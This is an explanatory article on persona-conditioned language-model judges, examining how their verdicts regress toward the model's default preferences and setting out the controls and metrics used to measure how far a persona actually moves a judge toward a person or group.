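# Regression toward the model's default preferences in persona-conditioned judging

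## What is a persona-conditioned judge, and what are its default preferences?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Developers also use language models to assess the output of other language models. A model in this role, called a judge, receives a question with one or more replies and returns a verdict on their quality. Some developers want the verdict of a particular person or group, so they add a description of that person or group, called a persona, to the judge's instructions. A judge with a persona in its instructions is a persona-conditioned judge.

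A judge can return much the same verdicts with a persona description as without one. When this happens, the verdicts misrepresent people whose tastes differ from the model's default preferences. This matters because developers use such verdicts to test and train systems that people use.

### What a judge does

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and open-ended questions have no answer key that a simple program could use to check replies. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed replacing human raters with strong large language models (LLMs), an approach they named "LLM-as-a-judge". Excluding ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Both figures are averages over randomly paired raters, so they don't show that GPT-4 could match any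 particular expert. Because the experts disagreed with one another on about a fifth of the votes, no single set of verdicts could have matched them all.

Judges usually take one of two forms. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two replies and picks one or, in some setups, declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores a single reply. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) contains a typical prompt for each. The grading prompt specifies a whole number from 0 to 100, based on helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and the comparison prompt allows A, B or a tie. Comparison can pick up small differences that separate scores miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems under test.

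Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write both forms as one expression:

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the material to assess, C is the context (the instructions and anything else in the prompt), ⊕ means that x and C go into the model together, P is the model, and E is its verdict. Adding a persona changes only C, so we can compare E with and without the persona.

Developers use these verdicts to rank competing models, label data for training new ones, and choose the best of several draft answers before a user sees any of them. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also mentions learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgments replace human ones during training.

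Most prompted judges are instruction-tuned models. These start as base models, which only predict how a text continues, and are then trained on requests and suitable answers until they behave like assistants. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to open-ended questions. The base model LLaMA-13B scored 2.61 out of 10, and Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations, scored 6.39. A reward model scores replies, usually after training on human preferences, and developers use its scores to train another model or choose among its outputs. *JudgeBench* (2024) explains that a reward model scores each reply separately and the higher score wins, whereas a pairwise judge sees both replies at once.

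### The same question with and without a persona

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a question from a public benchmark about why the second batch of pancakes browns so much faster than the first. One reply is simply that the pan is already hot. The other is longer and covers residual heat, leftover batter or oil, and the type of pan. Of 21 language-model judges, 18 judged the short reply more concise and all 21 judged the long one more explanatory. The benchmark counts the long reply as better, though a reader who wanted only a brief explanation might well disagree.

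Suppose that the question came from Marta, an invented user who likes terse answers. A judge without a persona might receive this instruction, followed by the question and the two replies:

> A user asked the question below and received two replies. Which reply would the user prefer? Answer A or B.

The persona-conditioned version adds her profile and changes nothing else:

> Marta, a 41-year-old electrician, asked the question below and received two replies. She wants one-sentence answers and dislikes background explanation. Which reply would she prefer? Answer A or B.

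Suppose also that the judge picks the long reply both before and after it is given the profile, but Marta would have picked the short one. The judge could make this mistake without misreading anything, since almost all of the judges in the pancake case could tell which reply was more concise. Cao and colleagues distinguish perception (how a judge compares two replies on individual qualities) from prioritization (how much each quality counts toward the verdict). They did not test personas, but in their terms Marta's judge may well have perceived that the short reply was more concise and given that too little weight.

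The prompts that researchers use differ in more than the profile. A prompt in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tells the model to be "an impartial judge" and pick the better answer. Its criteria include depth and level of detail, which favours thorough replies, but it also warns against letting length influence the decision. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, give the model a user profile and ask for the reply that this user would most likely prefer. Anyone comparing these two prompts would be changing both the persona and the task, and could not tell which had changed the verdict. Here, an unconditioned judge therefore means the same model given the same task without a persona.

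The default prompt in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) encourages the model to speculate about the person's preferences when it has no information about them. So even with no persona, the model may be judging for a user it has imagined.

### What a persona contains

Personas most often include demographic facts. For PRISM, a collection of feedback on chatbot replies from 1,500 people in 75 countries, Dong and colleagues gave their judges each participant's age, sex, race, countries of birth and residence, employment, education, marital status and religion. For OpinionQA, which is based on American opinion surveys, they added political party and ideology, which are closer to stated values. A third dataset supplied personality scores.

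Other personas come from what a person has said or done. *P-GenRM* (2026) gives its judge the user's self-description and replies the user preferred in the past. The prompt in *EpiPersona* (2026) has a slot for a preference profile, and *SynthesizeMe!* has a model write the persona from the user's earlier interactions. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the judge sees up to eight of a person's earlier verdicts instead of a description. In some conditions it also sees the reasons the person gave aloud while watching a replay of the task.

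A persona can also be a one-sentence description of a fictional person. *LLMRouter* (2026) covers routers, which are programs that decide which language model should answer a request. The router's training data comes from a judge that compares two answers in the role of one of 200 short personas, such as a 71-year-old retired nurse from Italy who volunteers in a hospice. The models that write the answers never receive the persona, and the router learns only from the judge's verdicts. If the nurse persona barely changes those verdicts, the router learns the judge's own preferences, and the developers label them as the nurse's.

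How much a persona can change a judge's verdict depends on what the persona contains. Dong and colleagues use the term "persona sparsity" for profiles with too little information relevant to the question. In their example, knowing that someone is a doctor reveals little about that person's favourite drinks. Marta's profile states the relevant preference outright, so sparsity cannot explain an unchanged verdict, which would be unsurprising if the profile gave only her age and trade.

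### Default preferences and majority preferences

The default preference is the verdict that the unconditioned judge gives, which for the pancake question was the long reply. The verdict should stay the same when the two replies are swapped, because some judges favour whichever comes first. When Zheng and colleagues swapped pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 chose the same answer in 65% of cases and an early Claude model in 24%. Those models are old now, but the precaution is still sensible because a verdict that changes with the order of the replies isn't evidence of a preference for long or short ones.

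Are defaults stable enough to deserve the name? Cao and colleagues give good reason to think so. They collected verdicts from 21 judges on about 50,000 pairs of replies, together with each judge's comparison of the replies on 87 qualities such as clarity and level of detail. For each judge j they then fitted the formula

Pr(judge j picks reply A) ≈ σ(b + w · d)

where d lists the judge's comparisons on the individual qualities, w holds the weight of each quality, b is a constant and σ converts the total into a probability. The weights describe a judge's behaviour and need not match anything inside the model. In an analysis that left out two judges with severe position bias, weights from one half of the data matched those from the other half closely (reliability of 0.91 to 0.99 within a judge), while the correlation between different judges averaged only 0.61. Each judge therefore has fairly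 settled priorities, and they are partly its own. On one pair of replies about home workouts, all 19 judges found the same reply more specific, and every judge with a consistent view found the other more insightful, yet they split 8 to 11 on which was better overall.

Many judges prefer thorough answers, but not all do. Zheng and colleagues tested judges with an attack that padded a list with a reworded copy of itself. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compares four judges and finds a bias related to length in three of them. Marta's problem is with one judge's default, so a different judge might have suited her without a profile.

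The majority preference is the verdict that most people in some stated population would give. It can differ from the model's default, even though developers train models on human ratings. In a study by He and colleagues, 21 trained annotators judged which of two replies was less harmful, with "neutral" as a third option. The annotators chose neutral 43.9% of the time, more often than they chose either reply. Four unconditioned judges chose it between 0.9% and 2.3% of the time, even though they first answered a separate question about whether there was any preference. The gap is too wide to dismiss, although these figures are totals across all the items and so do not give the majority view on each one, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

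Related evidence comes from survey simulation, where a model predicts how people will answer questions instead of judging replies. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared average human answers with the average predictions of GPT-4.1, which had a detailed persona for each participant. Across 133 questions, the model's averages correlated with the human ones at 0.77 but differed from them by about 9 points on a typical question, on a scale of 0 to 100.

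Regression toward the default means that the persona-conditioned verdict is closer to the default preference than the described person's own verdict is. For example, if the unconditioned judge gives the long pancake reply 8 out of 10 and Marta would give it 3, a persona-conditioned score of 7 has regressed most of the way to the default, and a score of 4 has regressed slightly. A score of 1 is overshoot, because the persona has moved the verdict further from the default than Marta's own score. Steerability is the general term for how far a persona moves a model's verdicts toward those of the person or group it describes.

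The pattern appears in aggregate in He and colleagues' harmlessness task. After the judges received examples of an annotator's earlier verdicts, their use of "neutral" rose to between 10% and 20%, depending on the model. All four models moved less than halfway to the annotators' rate of 43.9%.

A verdict that stays the same when a persona is added can still be correct, because many people share the default on many questions. In Dong and colleagues' test on PRISM, a judge with no persona picked the participant's preferred reply 68.5% of the time. A persona needs to change the verdict only where the person and the default disagree, and isolating those cases is a measurement problem.

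"The judge falls back on its default" and "the judge falls back on the majority" are therefore separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. Marta's result fits both claims if most people like the long pancake reply, but only the first if most people side with her. A judge that fell back on majority opinion would fail only people with minority views, whereas one that falls back on its own default can fail nearly everyone on a question where few people share the model's preference.

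### How this differs from regression to the mean

In statistics, "regression to the mean" is a different effect that can occur without a language model. When chance contributes to a measurement, a more ordinary result tends to follow an unusually high or low one, because the luck that helped produce the first is unlikely to repeat. For example, Marta might pick the short reply on a hurried morning and feel less strongly about it in the evening. Anyone who had only her morning answer would overestimate how unusual she is.

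Ahn and colleagues measured this kind of noise using a survey in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. They took each answer's distance from the item mean, the average human answer to that question, and split the variation in those distances into a part that persisted (61.2%) and a part that did not (38.8%). If answers were equally spread out on both occasions, someone who first answered 20 points above the average would land about 12 points above it the second time, so a forecaster who had only the first answer should predict about 12. Moving a prediction partway toward the average can therefore be statistically sound.

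Regression toward the default comes from how the model handles the persona, not from noise in people's answers, and it pulls judgments toward the model's own verdict, wherever the human average lies. Asking Marta the same question ten times would average out her moods but wouldn't correct a judge that picks the long reply for her every time. Noise also doesn't explain most of what models miss about individuals. In the same survey, persona-based predictions from GPT-4.1-mini explained 5.3% of the variation in people's distances from the item mean, though noise leaves 61.2% of it predictable. That shortfall doesn't prove that the model fell back on a default, since predictions can also miss by straying in the wrong direction.

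## How can one tell that a judge has fallen back on its default?

A persona-conditioned judge's accuracy, the share of cases in which it picks the same reply as the person, can be high even when the judge ignores every persona it receives.

### Why plain accuracy hides the problem

Suppose that 100 users compare the same two replies, and that 80 prefer reply A and 20 prefer reply B. One judge receives each user's profile and picks A every time, so its accuracy is 80%. A second judge is right for 65 of the 80 users who prefer A and 13 of the 20 who prefer B, so its accuracy is 78%. The first judge is more accurate overall, although it is wrong for all 20 users in the minority and the second is right for 13 of them.

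Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on users who prefer A and its accuracy on users who prefer B, so both groups count equally regardless of size. The first judge gets (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, and the second gets (81.25% + 65%) / 2, or about 73%.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends this measure for choosing between judges that label single replies, for example as safe or unsafe, where one label is usually rare. In one of its cases, 20% of the replies belonged to the rarer class. A judge that caught a fifth of those replies had higher plain accuracy than one that caught a quarter of them (84% against 83%), but lower balanced accuracy.

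Youden's J combines the two shares into one number, their sum minus 1. J is 0 for any judge that returns the same verdict for everybody, and about 0.46 for the second judge above. If a developer uses the judges to estimate how many users prefer B in two countries, where the true figures are 20% and 50%, the first judge's estimate is 0% for both. The second judge's estimates are 28% and about 42%, provided its error rates stay the same. The 30-point gap between the countries shrinks to about 14 points because it is multiplied by J (30 × 0.46).

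Collot and colleagues add that plain accuracy is suitable for pairwise comparisons because they produce balanced labels anyway. That is true of labels such as "first reply" and "second reply", but balance between those labels doesn't help detect a judge that has fallen back on its default. If half of the 100 users see A first, then 50 users prefer the first reply and 50 prefer the second. The judge that always says A is right for 40 users in each of these groups, so its balanced accuracy is 80%. For balanced accuracy to reveal the default, the two classes have to be the replies themselves or, across many questions, the popular and the unpopular choice.

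Even a correctly computed score of 50% is ambiguous, because a judge that chose at random would get it too. A judge that always picks A might be returning its own default or predicting what most people prefer. Distinguishing these explanations requires further comparisons.

### The controls

The most basic control is the unconditioned judge, which gets the same prompt without the persona. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) removes only the profile line from its prompt and leaves the question, text and answer options unchanged. If the unconditioned judge in the example also picks A for all 100 users, the profiles have added nothing to the first judge's 80%.

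Counting changed verdicts as well as correct ones helps, since equal numbers of good and bad changes would leave accuracy unchanged. Some verdicts change by chance, though. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, had language models answer survey questions in the role of real respondents. When they sent GPT-5-mini the same prompt twice, about 29.5% of the pairs of answers differed. With a model that variable, a persona that changed 30% of the verdicts might have had no effect, so the unconditioned prompt needs repeat runs too.

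A judge that becomes more accurate when given a persona may have moved toward the popular answer rather than toward that person's answer. The majority-answer baseline checks for this by predicting the most common human answer for everyone. He and colleagues take the majority label among an item's three annotators, including the one being predicted, which slightly inflates the baseline's accuracy. Ahn and colleagues, who use numerical answers, avoid this problem by dividing participants into five sets and predicting each person's answer from the average answer in the other four. Losing to this baseline doesn't prove that a judge ignores personas, because the baseline draws on human answers that the judge never saw.

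Researchers test whether any persona would have done as well by giving the judge another user's persona and scoring its verdict against the original person. In He and colleagues' version, the examples come from other annotators, while the model and the number and type of examples stay the same. Ahn and colleagues instead shuffled existing predictions among the participants of each study 10,000 times, which cut their measure of individual accuracy from 4.44% to at most 0.036%. If Marta's judge starts to pick short replies, and does the same for her when given the retired nurse's profile, then the change came from having a profile at all, not from what the profile contained. Two people can share a taste, so an average over many swaps is better evidence than a single swap.

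A judge can also predict some people's labels without looking at the replies. If an annotator chooses "neutral" on 60 items out of 100, a judge that always answers "neutral" scores 60%. He and colleagues therefore compare their judges with each person's most frequent label. In a forced choice between two replies in random order, this comparison is nearly useless if the labels are "first" and "second". For Marta, the informative label would be "the shorter reply". A judge that always picked the shorter reply might serve her quite well, but it would have learned only one thing about her.

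The last control is to score the judge only on deviation items, where the person disagrees with the majority. A judge that always returns the majority answer scores zero on them. In the example, the deviation items are the judgments of the 20 users who prefer B, and the two judges score 0% and 65%. He and colleagues left out items on which all three annotators differed. Of the remaining judgments, 20.2% in their harmlessness task and 23.3% in their helpfulness task were deviations.

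Deviation items are easy to misuse, because a contrarian judge that always answered B would get all 20 right. The other 80 users therefore still matter. He and colleagues address this with "alignment lift", which is how much more often the judge departs from the majority when the person does than when the person doesn't. The second judge answers B for 65% of the users who prefer B and 18.75% of those who prefer A, a lift of about 0.46, while the contrarian judge's lift is 0. With only two options, alignment lift equals Youden's J.

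Deviation items test for fallback on the majority's preference, which may differ from the model's default. If the model's default had been B, a judge that ignored every profile would have scored 100% on the 20 deviation items. A similar problem can arise in the harmlessness task, because a judge that rarely outputs "neutral" will sometimes agree by accident with an annotator who dissents from a neutral majority. Comparison with the unconditioned judge's score on the same items would reveal such accidents. A better test uses the items on which the person disagrees with the default, because a judge that never leaves its default scores zero on them.

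### Measuring movement toward a group

Members of a group rarely all agree, so Occhipinti and colleagues compared full distributions of ratings. They asked judges to rate texts on five-point scales, for instance from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". The group's distribution is the share of members who chose each point, and the model's is the probability it assigns to each point. Averages would hide disagreement within a group. In one of their examples, four men rated a comment 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both averages are 2.5, but the women disagreed much more than the men.

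The comparison uses the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD). If each distribution is a row of piles of earth, one on each point of the scale, EMD is the least work that turns one row into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the number of steps it travels. On a scale with K points,

EMD(p, q) = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |P₍K−1₎ − Q₍K−1₎|

where p and q are the two distributions, and P and Q are their running totals up to each point. The largest possible value is K − 1, when all the earth has to travel from one end to the other. Dividing by that value gives a similarity score between 0 and 1:

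s = 1 − EMD / (K − 1)

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used this score to compare models with respondents to American opinion surveys because they wanted a measure that accounts for the order of the answers. If everyone in a survey answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that answers "not at all", but measures that ignore order treat both as equally wrong.

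The effect of a persona is then the change in s when the persona is added:

Δs = s(verdict with persona, group) − s(verdict without persona, group)

A positive Δs means that the persona brought the verdict closer to the group, and a negative one means that it took the verdict further away. Zero is harder to read, as this invented case shows:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
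| Group | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Default | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| With persona | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The running totals from point 1 to point 4 are 0, 0, 0.5 and 1 for the group, and 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 for the default. They differ by 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so EMD is 1 and s is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. For the verdict with the persona, the totals are 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, the differences from the group are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and s is again 0.75. Δs is therefore 0, as it would be if the judge had ignored the persona, but the average rating rose by two points when a rise of one would have matched the group. Reporting the change in the average rating alongside Δs is necessary to tell these two cases apart.

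A positive Δs can mislead as well. Occhipinti and colleagues found that unconditioned judges gave an average politeness rating of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, while human annotators gave 0.58. Anything that raises such a judge's ratings will tend to bring them closer to those of most groups, whether or not the judge is responding to the group described in the prompt. So the researchers also compared the shift each profile caused with the group's own difference from the average annotator.

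A judge can also score well by being vague. In the example above, a judge that put a probability of 0.2 on each of the five points, and so expressed no view, would get s = 0.775, higher than either of the other verdicts. One of Occhipinti and colleagues' checks, mode accuracy, gives credit only when the model's most probable answer is also the group's most common one. Another check keeps a single random rating per group for each text, so that a group isn't easier to match just because it has more annotators.

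### Measuring movement toward one person

Individual ratings need a different correction. Some questions draw high ratings from nearly everyone, so a judge that gives each user the item mean can correlate well with one person's ratings across many questions without using a persona at all. Ahn and colleagues remove this advantage by subtracting the human item mean from both the person's answer and the prediction. What remains is the actual deviation, d, and the predicted deviation, d̂. Their measure, de-meaned R², is the squared correlation between the two over all pairs of people and questions:

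de-meaned R² = [Corr(d, d̂)]²

A judge that gives its default answer for everyone scores zero, because the actual deviations on each question sum to zero and a constant prediction does not vary with them.

However, correlation ignores the size of the predicted deviations. Suppose that four people's actual deviations from the mean are −20, −10, +10 and +20. Predicted deviations of −2, −1, +1 and +2 give a de-meaned R² of 1, although they reproduce only a tenth of the real differences. Predictions of −40, −20, +20 and +40 also give 1. So do +2, +1, −1 and −2, which put every person on the wrong side of the mean, because squaring removes the minus sign. The slope, meaning the change in the prediction for each point of actual deviation, is 0.1, 2 and −0.1 in these three cases. A report of de-meaned R² should therefore include the slope.

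Measuring the slope against a single answer from each person lowers it even for an excellent judge, because single answers contain noise. In the repeated survey described earlier, 61.2% of the variation in deviations was stable, so a judge that predicted the stable part perfectly would have a slope of only about 0.61 against one set of answers. Suchecki and Florès avoid this problem by estimating the average human answer for each profile and measuring the slope against that. A slope of 1 then means that the model's answers differ between profiles about as much as people's do. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the slope was 2.005 on whether most people can be trusted and 0.278 on interest in politics, neither of which can be seen from the average of 1.151 over all 15 questions. However, this method tests whether the model follows the profile, and a model could do that well and still predict a particular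 person's answers badly.

The slope alone also can't identify what is pulling the verdicts. Take two users who would give a reply 3 and 7 out of 10, and a judge whose default is 8. If each verdict lands halfway between the user's rating and the default, the verdicts are 5.5 and 7.5. If each lands halfway between the user's rating and the human average of 5, they are 4 and 6. The slope is 0.5 either way, but the level differs. Suchecki and Florès describe model answers with a line that has both parts, which for this example is

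verdict = g × (user's own rating) + δ

where g is the slope and δ is a constant. Here δ is 4 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. When g is between 0 and 1, the point toward which the judge pulls everyone is δ / (1 − g), which gives 8, the default, in the first case and 5, the human average, in the second. With real data the estimate would be rough, and only a run without personas could confirm that the point really is the default.

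### Four outcomes

For a single rating, the movement that a persona causes can be written as a fraction of the movement that was due:

m = (verdict with persona − default) / (person's own verdict − default)

A value of 1 is exactly right. With Marta's rating of 3 for the long pancake reply and the default of 8, the ways to miss look like this:

| Outcome | Verdict with persona | m |
|---|---|---|
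| No movement | 8 | 0 |
| Too little | 7 | 0.2 |
| Too much | 1 | 1.4 |
| Wrong direction | 9 | −0.2 |

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, draw a related distinction between two kinds of error in models that rewrite text on request: miscalibration (too much or too little of the requested change) and side effects (changes nobody asked for). Their miscalibration score ignores the direction of the error, so verdicts of 5 and 1 for Marta would both score 0.4, whereas m would be 0.6 for the first and 1.4 for the second. Side effects could matter for judges too. A profile that mentions only brevity might also change how a judge scores politeness, and a single overall rating would not reveal this.

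The fraction is undefined when the person agrees with the default, because no movement is needed and any movement is a mistake. When a judge returns only A or B, these mistakes are the main sign that it moves too much, since its choice either flips or doesn't. If the default in the 80/20 example is A, the second judge failed to move for 7 users who prefer B and moved needlessly for 15 who prefer A. The model's probabilities for A and B, if the developer can get them, also show smaller movements.

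Only the first two outcomes in the table are fallback. A measure based only on distance from the default would also include a verdict of 9, but there the persona has pushed the verdict away from Marta. A repair that makes the judge respond more strongly to the profile could improve a verdict of 7 but would make a 1 or a 9 worse.

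## How well do judges given a persona predict one person's choices?

Judges given a persona usually predict one person's choices better than chance. However, predictions that use no information about the person often do about as well, and sometimes better.

### Early accuracy figures

By 2024 researchers were using persona-conditioned judges to evaluate personalized systems, often without checking the verdicts against real people's choices. Dong and colleagues ran that check with four models and four datasets. Besides PRISM and OpinionQA, they used Empathetic Conversation, in which people wrote about their reactions to news articles, and Personal Reddit, a set of posts labelled with facts about the people who wrote them. The judge chose between two responses, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

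| Dataset | GPT-4 | Command R+ | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | 95% | 96% | 95% | 80% |
| PRISM | 73% | 72% | 72% | 66% |
| OpinionQA | 64% | 62% | 63% | 57% |
| Empathetic Conversation | 59% | 54% | 51% | 53% |

The Personal Reddit scores are probably high because the task is easy. Only one of the two responses contains something that matches the profile, so the judge just has to find the match. Dong and colleagues consider this closer to following instructions than to personalization. At the other extreme, the articles in Empathetic Conversation were mostly distressing and drew similar reactions from different people, so there was little variation for a profile to explain.

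PRISM is the closest of the four to a judge's ordinary work, because its participants rated chatbot replies. GPT-4's 73% is only 4.5 points above the 68.5% that a judge with no persona achieved. In an earlier version of the paper, Dong and colleagues explain that one of the two PRISM replies is often so much better that the preferred choice is obvious whatever the persona.

Allowing ties didn't improve accuracy. GPT-4 stayed at 73% on PRISM but fell to 42% on Empathetic Conversation, where guessing randomly among the three options would give 33%. The models rarely chose a tie even when it was correct, much as the judges in the harmlessness task rarely chose "neutral".

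A score of 64% could reflect a weak judge or a profile with too little information. Dong and colleagues gave 300 OpinionQA cases to crowd workers, who read the same profiles and followed the same instructions as the models. Three workers answered each case, and the majority answer counted. The workers were right in 190 cases (63%) and GPT-4 in 187 (62%). GPT-4 therefore did about as well as a small panel of strangers with the same information. That is a modest standard, since two workers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time. Even with similar accuracy, GPT-4 and the workers may have made different mistakes, with GPT-4 erring mostly toward its default preferences and the workers erring in many directions.

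### Cases in which the judge is certain

Dong and colleagues also had each judge state its certainty on a scale from 1 to 100, and they treated 80 as the threshold for a certain verdict. For GPT-4 the results were:

| Dataset | Certain verdicts | Accuracy when certain | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 120 of 991 | 90% | 70% |
| OpinionQA | 480 of 3,015 | 80% | 60% |
| Empathetic Conversation | 4 of 506 | 100% | 59% |

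The 20-point gains on PRISM and OpinionQA rest on enough cases to take seriously, but the last row has only four cases, too few to support a conclusion. The judge's verdicts are unreliable on most cases, and a developer who kept only the certain ones would discard 84% of OpinionQA and 88% of PRISM.

The same threshold worked very differently for other models. Command R+'s certainty met it in only 2 of 3,015 OpinionQA cases. GPT-3.5's met it in 2,890 of 2,992, but the model was right in only 57% of those, so its certainty was not a useful guide to accuracy. Anyone using a threshold therefore has to set it separately for each model and check it against real people's choices.

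GPT-4's high accuracy when it is certain has two possible explanations. It may be certain when the profile is informative, or when one reply is plainly better for everybody. A further experiment supports the first. When Dong and colleagues cut the OpinionQA profiles to location, education and ethnicity, the number of certain verdicts fell from 480 to 239, and with location alone it fell to zero. On PRISM, the number went from 120 to 115 and then to zero. GPT-4's certainty therefore depended on what the profile contained, but the certain verdicts may still have matched its default. Running GPT-4 without a profile on the same 120 PRISM cases would be a simple way to find out.

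In the comparison with crowd workers, GPT-4 was right in 38 of the 48 cases where it was certain (79%), and the workers were right in 30 of the 42 where they were certain (71%). Dong and colleagues count this as surpassing human performance, but with so few cases, the eight-point gap could easily be chance.

### Predictions that ignore the person

More recent and much larger tests come from survey research. Ahn and colleagues tested predictions of survey answers, not judgments of replies, so their results apply to judges only by analogy. The analogy is still useful because both tasks have a model read a description of a person and predict that person's response.

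Ahn and colleagues used four public datasets. Twin-2K-500 contains the answers of 2,058 people to more than 500 questions. In the Megastudy, participants from the same pool answered new questions. SocSci210 is a collection of 210 social science experiments, and ANES is an American election survey from 2016. For each dataset, Ahn and colleagues scored the model that its creators or earlier researchers had used to imitate the participants, and compared it with the item-mean baseline, which uses no persona and predicts the average answer of the other participants.

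| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | De-meaned R² of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and mostly reflects how close the prediction came to the answer. Its exact definition varies between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The baseline had the highest accuracy in all four rows.

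The comparison somewhat favors the average answer, because the models never saw how other people had answered the question. A developer with a new question would also have no average to use. Even so, the table shows that a respectable accuracy score implies little about knowledge of the person. In Twin-2K-500, participants who answered the same questions again matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.6. The model reached 89% of that figure, and the average answer reached 93%. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used language models in place of human respondents. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of the six included the average answer as a baseline.

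De-meaned R² is more informative because it measures how well predictions track people's differences from the average. It ranged from 1.8% to 10.8%, and the highest value comes from only four political questions. Noise in people's answers limits the score in Twin-2K-500 to 61.2%, and the model reached about 9% of that limit. Ahn and colleagues cite similarly weak results from other researchers: an average per-question correlation of about 0.2 across the 164 questions of the original Megastudy, and a median of 0.03 in another study.

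A test with users of a research tool had much the same result, and in this test the models acted as judges. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) describes MyScholarQA, a system that reads papers a researcher has chosen, writes a profile of the researcher's interests, proposes ways to tailor a report and then writes it. Twenty-one computer science researchers each used the system during a 90-minute interview. The interviews produced 1,044 judgments, 73% favourable. The complaints fell into recognizable types, such as profiles that used the wrong technical terms for someone's field, proposals that narrowed the report too much and text too vague to be informative.

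Balepur and colleagues then tested whether four language-model judges could predict these reactions. For each type of complaint, they matched every output a user disliked with two the same user liked, one chosen for its similar style. A judge that always predicted "liked" would have been right two-thirds of the time. The judges saw the user's papers and the other material the user had seen, along with six worked examples and a definition of the complaint. None did significantly better than always predicting "liked" on any type of complaint. Using fewer examples or leaving out the definition made no real difference.

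The lack of a statistically significant result doesn't prove that the judges had no predictive ability, especially when the complaints are divided into so many types. Balepur and colleagues also acknowledge that another prompt, or a model trained on more data, might do better. But the judges had far more information than a demographic profile and still failed to predict which outputs a user would reject.

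An earlier part of the same study suggests that a judge can respond strongly to a profile and still misjudge the person. With simulated users, a judge preferred proposals tailored to the profile over generic ones in 91% to 95% of comparisons. When five real users tried an early version of the system, they liked tailored and generic proposals about equally often. The sample is tiny, and the two groups saw different proposals. But the judge seems to have treated a proposal's resemblance to the profile as a sign that the person would want it, so the mismatch doesn't look like a return to the model's default preferences.

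### What the predictions miss about a person

A person can differ from the average in more than one way. Ahn and colleagues therefore divide each answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The person signal is a person's stable tendency to answer higher or lower than others across all questions. The person-by-item signal is the stable difference that remains on a particular question after that overall tendency is removed.

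Marta rated the long pancake reply 3. Suppose the average rating was 6. If Marta is generally a slightly harsh rater, her person signal might be −1. Her dislike of long explanations might account for another −2.5, and a good mood that day for +0.5. The sum is 6 − 1 − 2.5 + 0.5 = 3.

In Twin-2K-500, the person signal made up 6.4% of the variation around the item means and the person-by-item signal 54.8%, with noise accounting for the rest. Most stable differences between people are therefore specific to the question. The model recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. The participants' own earlier answers to the same questions, which the model never saw, recovered 88% of the person signal and 58% of the person-by-item signal. He et al. take a related approach with judges, simulating each annotator from that annotator's past verdicts on different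 items.

If judges of replies behave in the same way, they would probably predict one person's pairwise choices poorly. Marta's general harshness lowers her ratings of both replies equally, so it doesn't affect which one she prefers. Only the person-by-item signal can make her choose differently from other people, and the model mostly missed that signal.

On ten questions about people's own support for various policies, the model recovered person-by-item signal equal to 13.4% of the variation around the item means. On 29 questions about other matters, it recovered only 0.4%, although people's stable differences on those questions were almost as large. A persona evidently helps when it contains something related to the question. As Ahn and colleagues say, the comparison can't establish whether the other personas lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it.

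Richer personas improved predictions, but from a very low base. With GPT-4.1 on the Megastudy, de-meaned R² was 0.10% with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographic facts and 4.44% with a full record of the person's earlier survey answers, psychological measures and cognitive tests. Telling the model to reason step by step did not raise it further, and neither did switching to GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Pro, which scored between 2.19% and 3.44%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest models of late 2026 remain untested on this measure.

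The records contained more predictive information than the language model used, as the scores of a simple statistical model show. That model was trained on the same records and on other participants' answers to each question, and it reached 9.0% on the Megastudy and 15.4% on Twin-2K-500. Unlike the language model, it could learn from those other answers which facts about a person mattered for which question.

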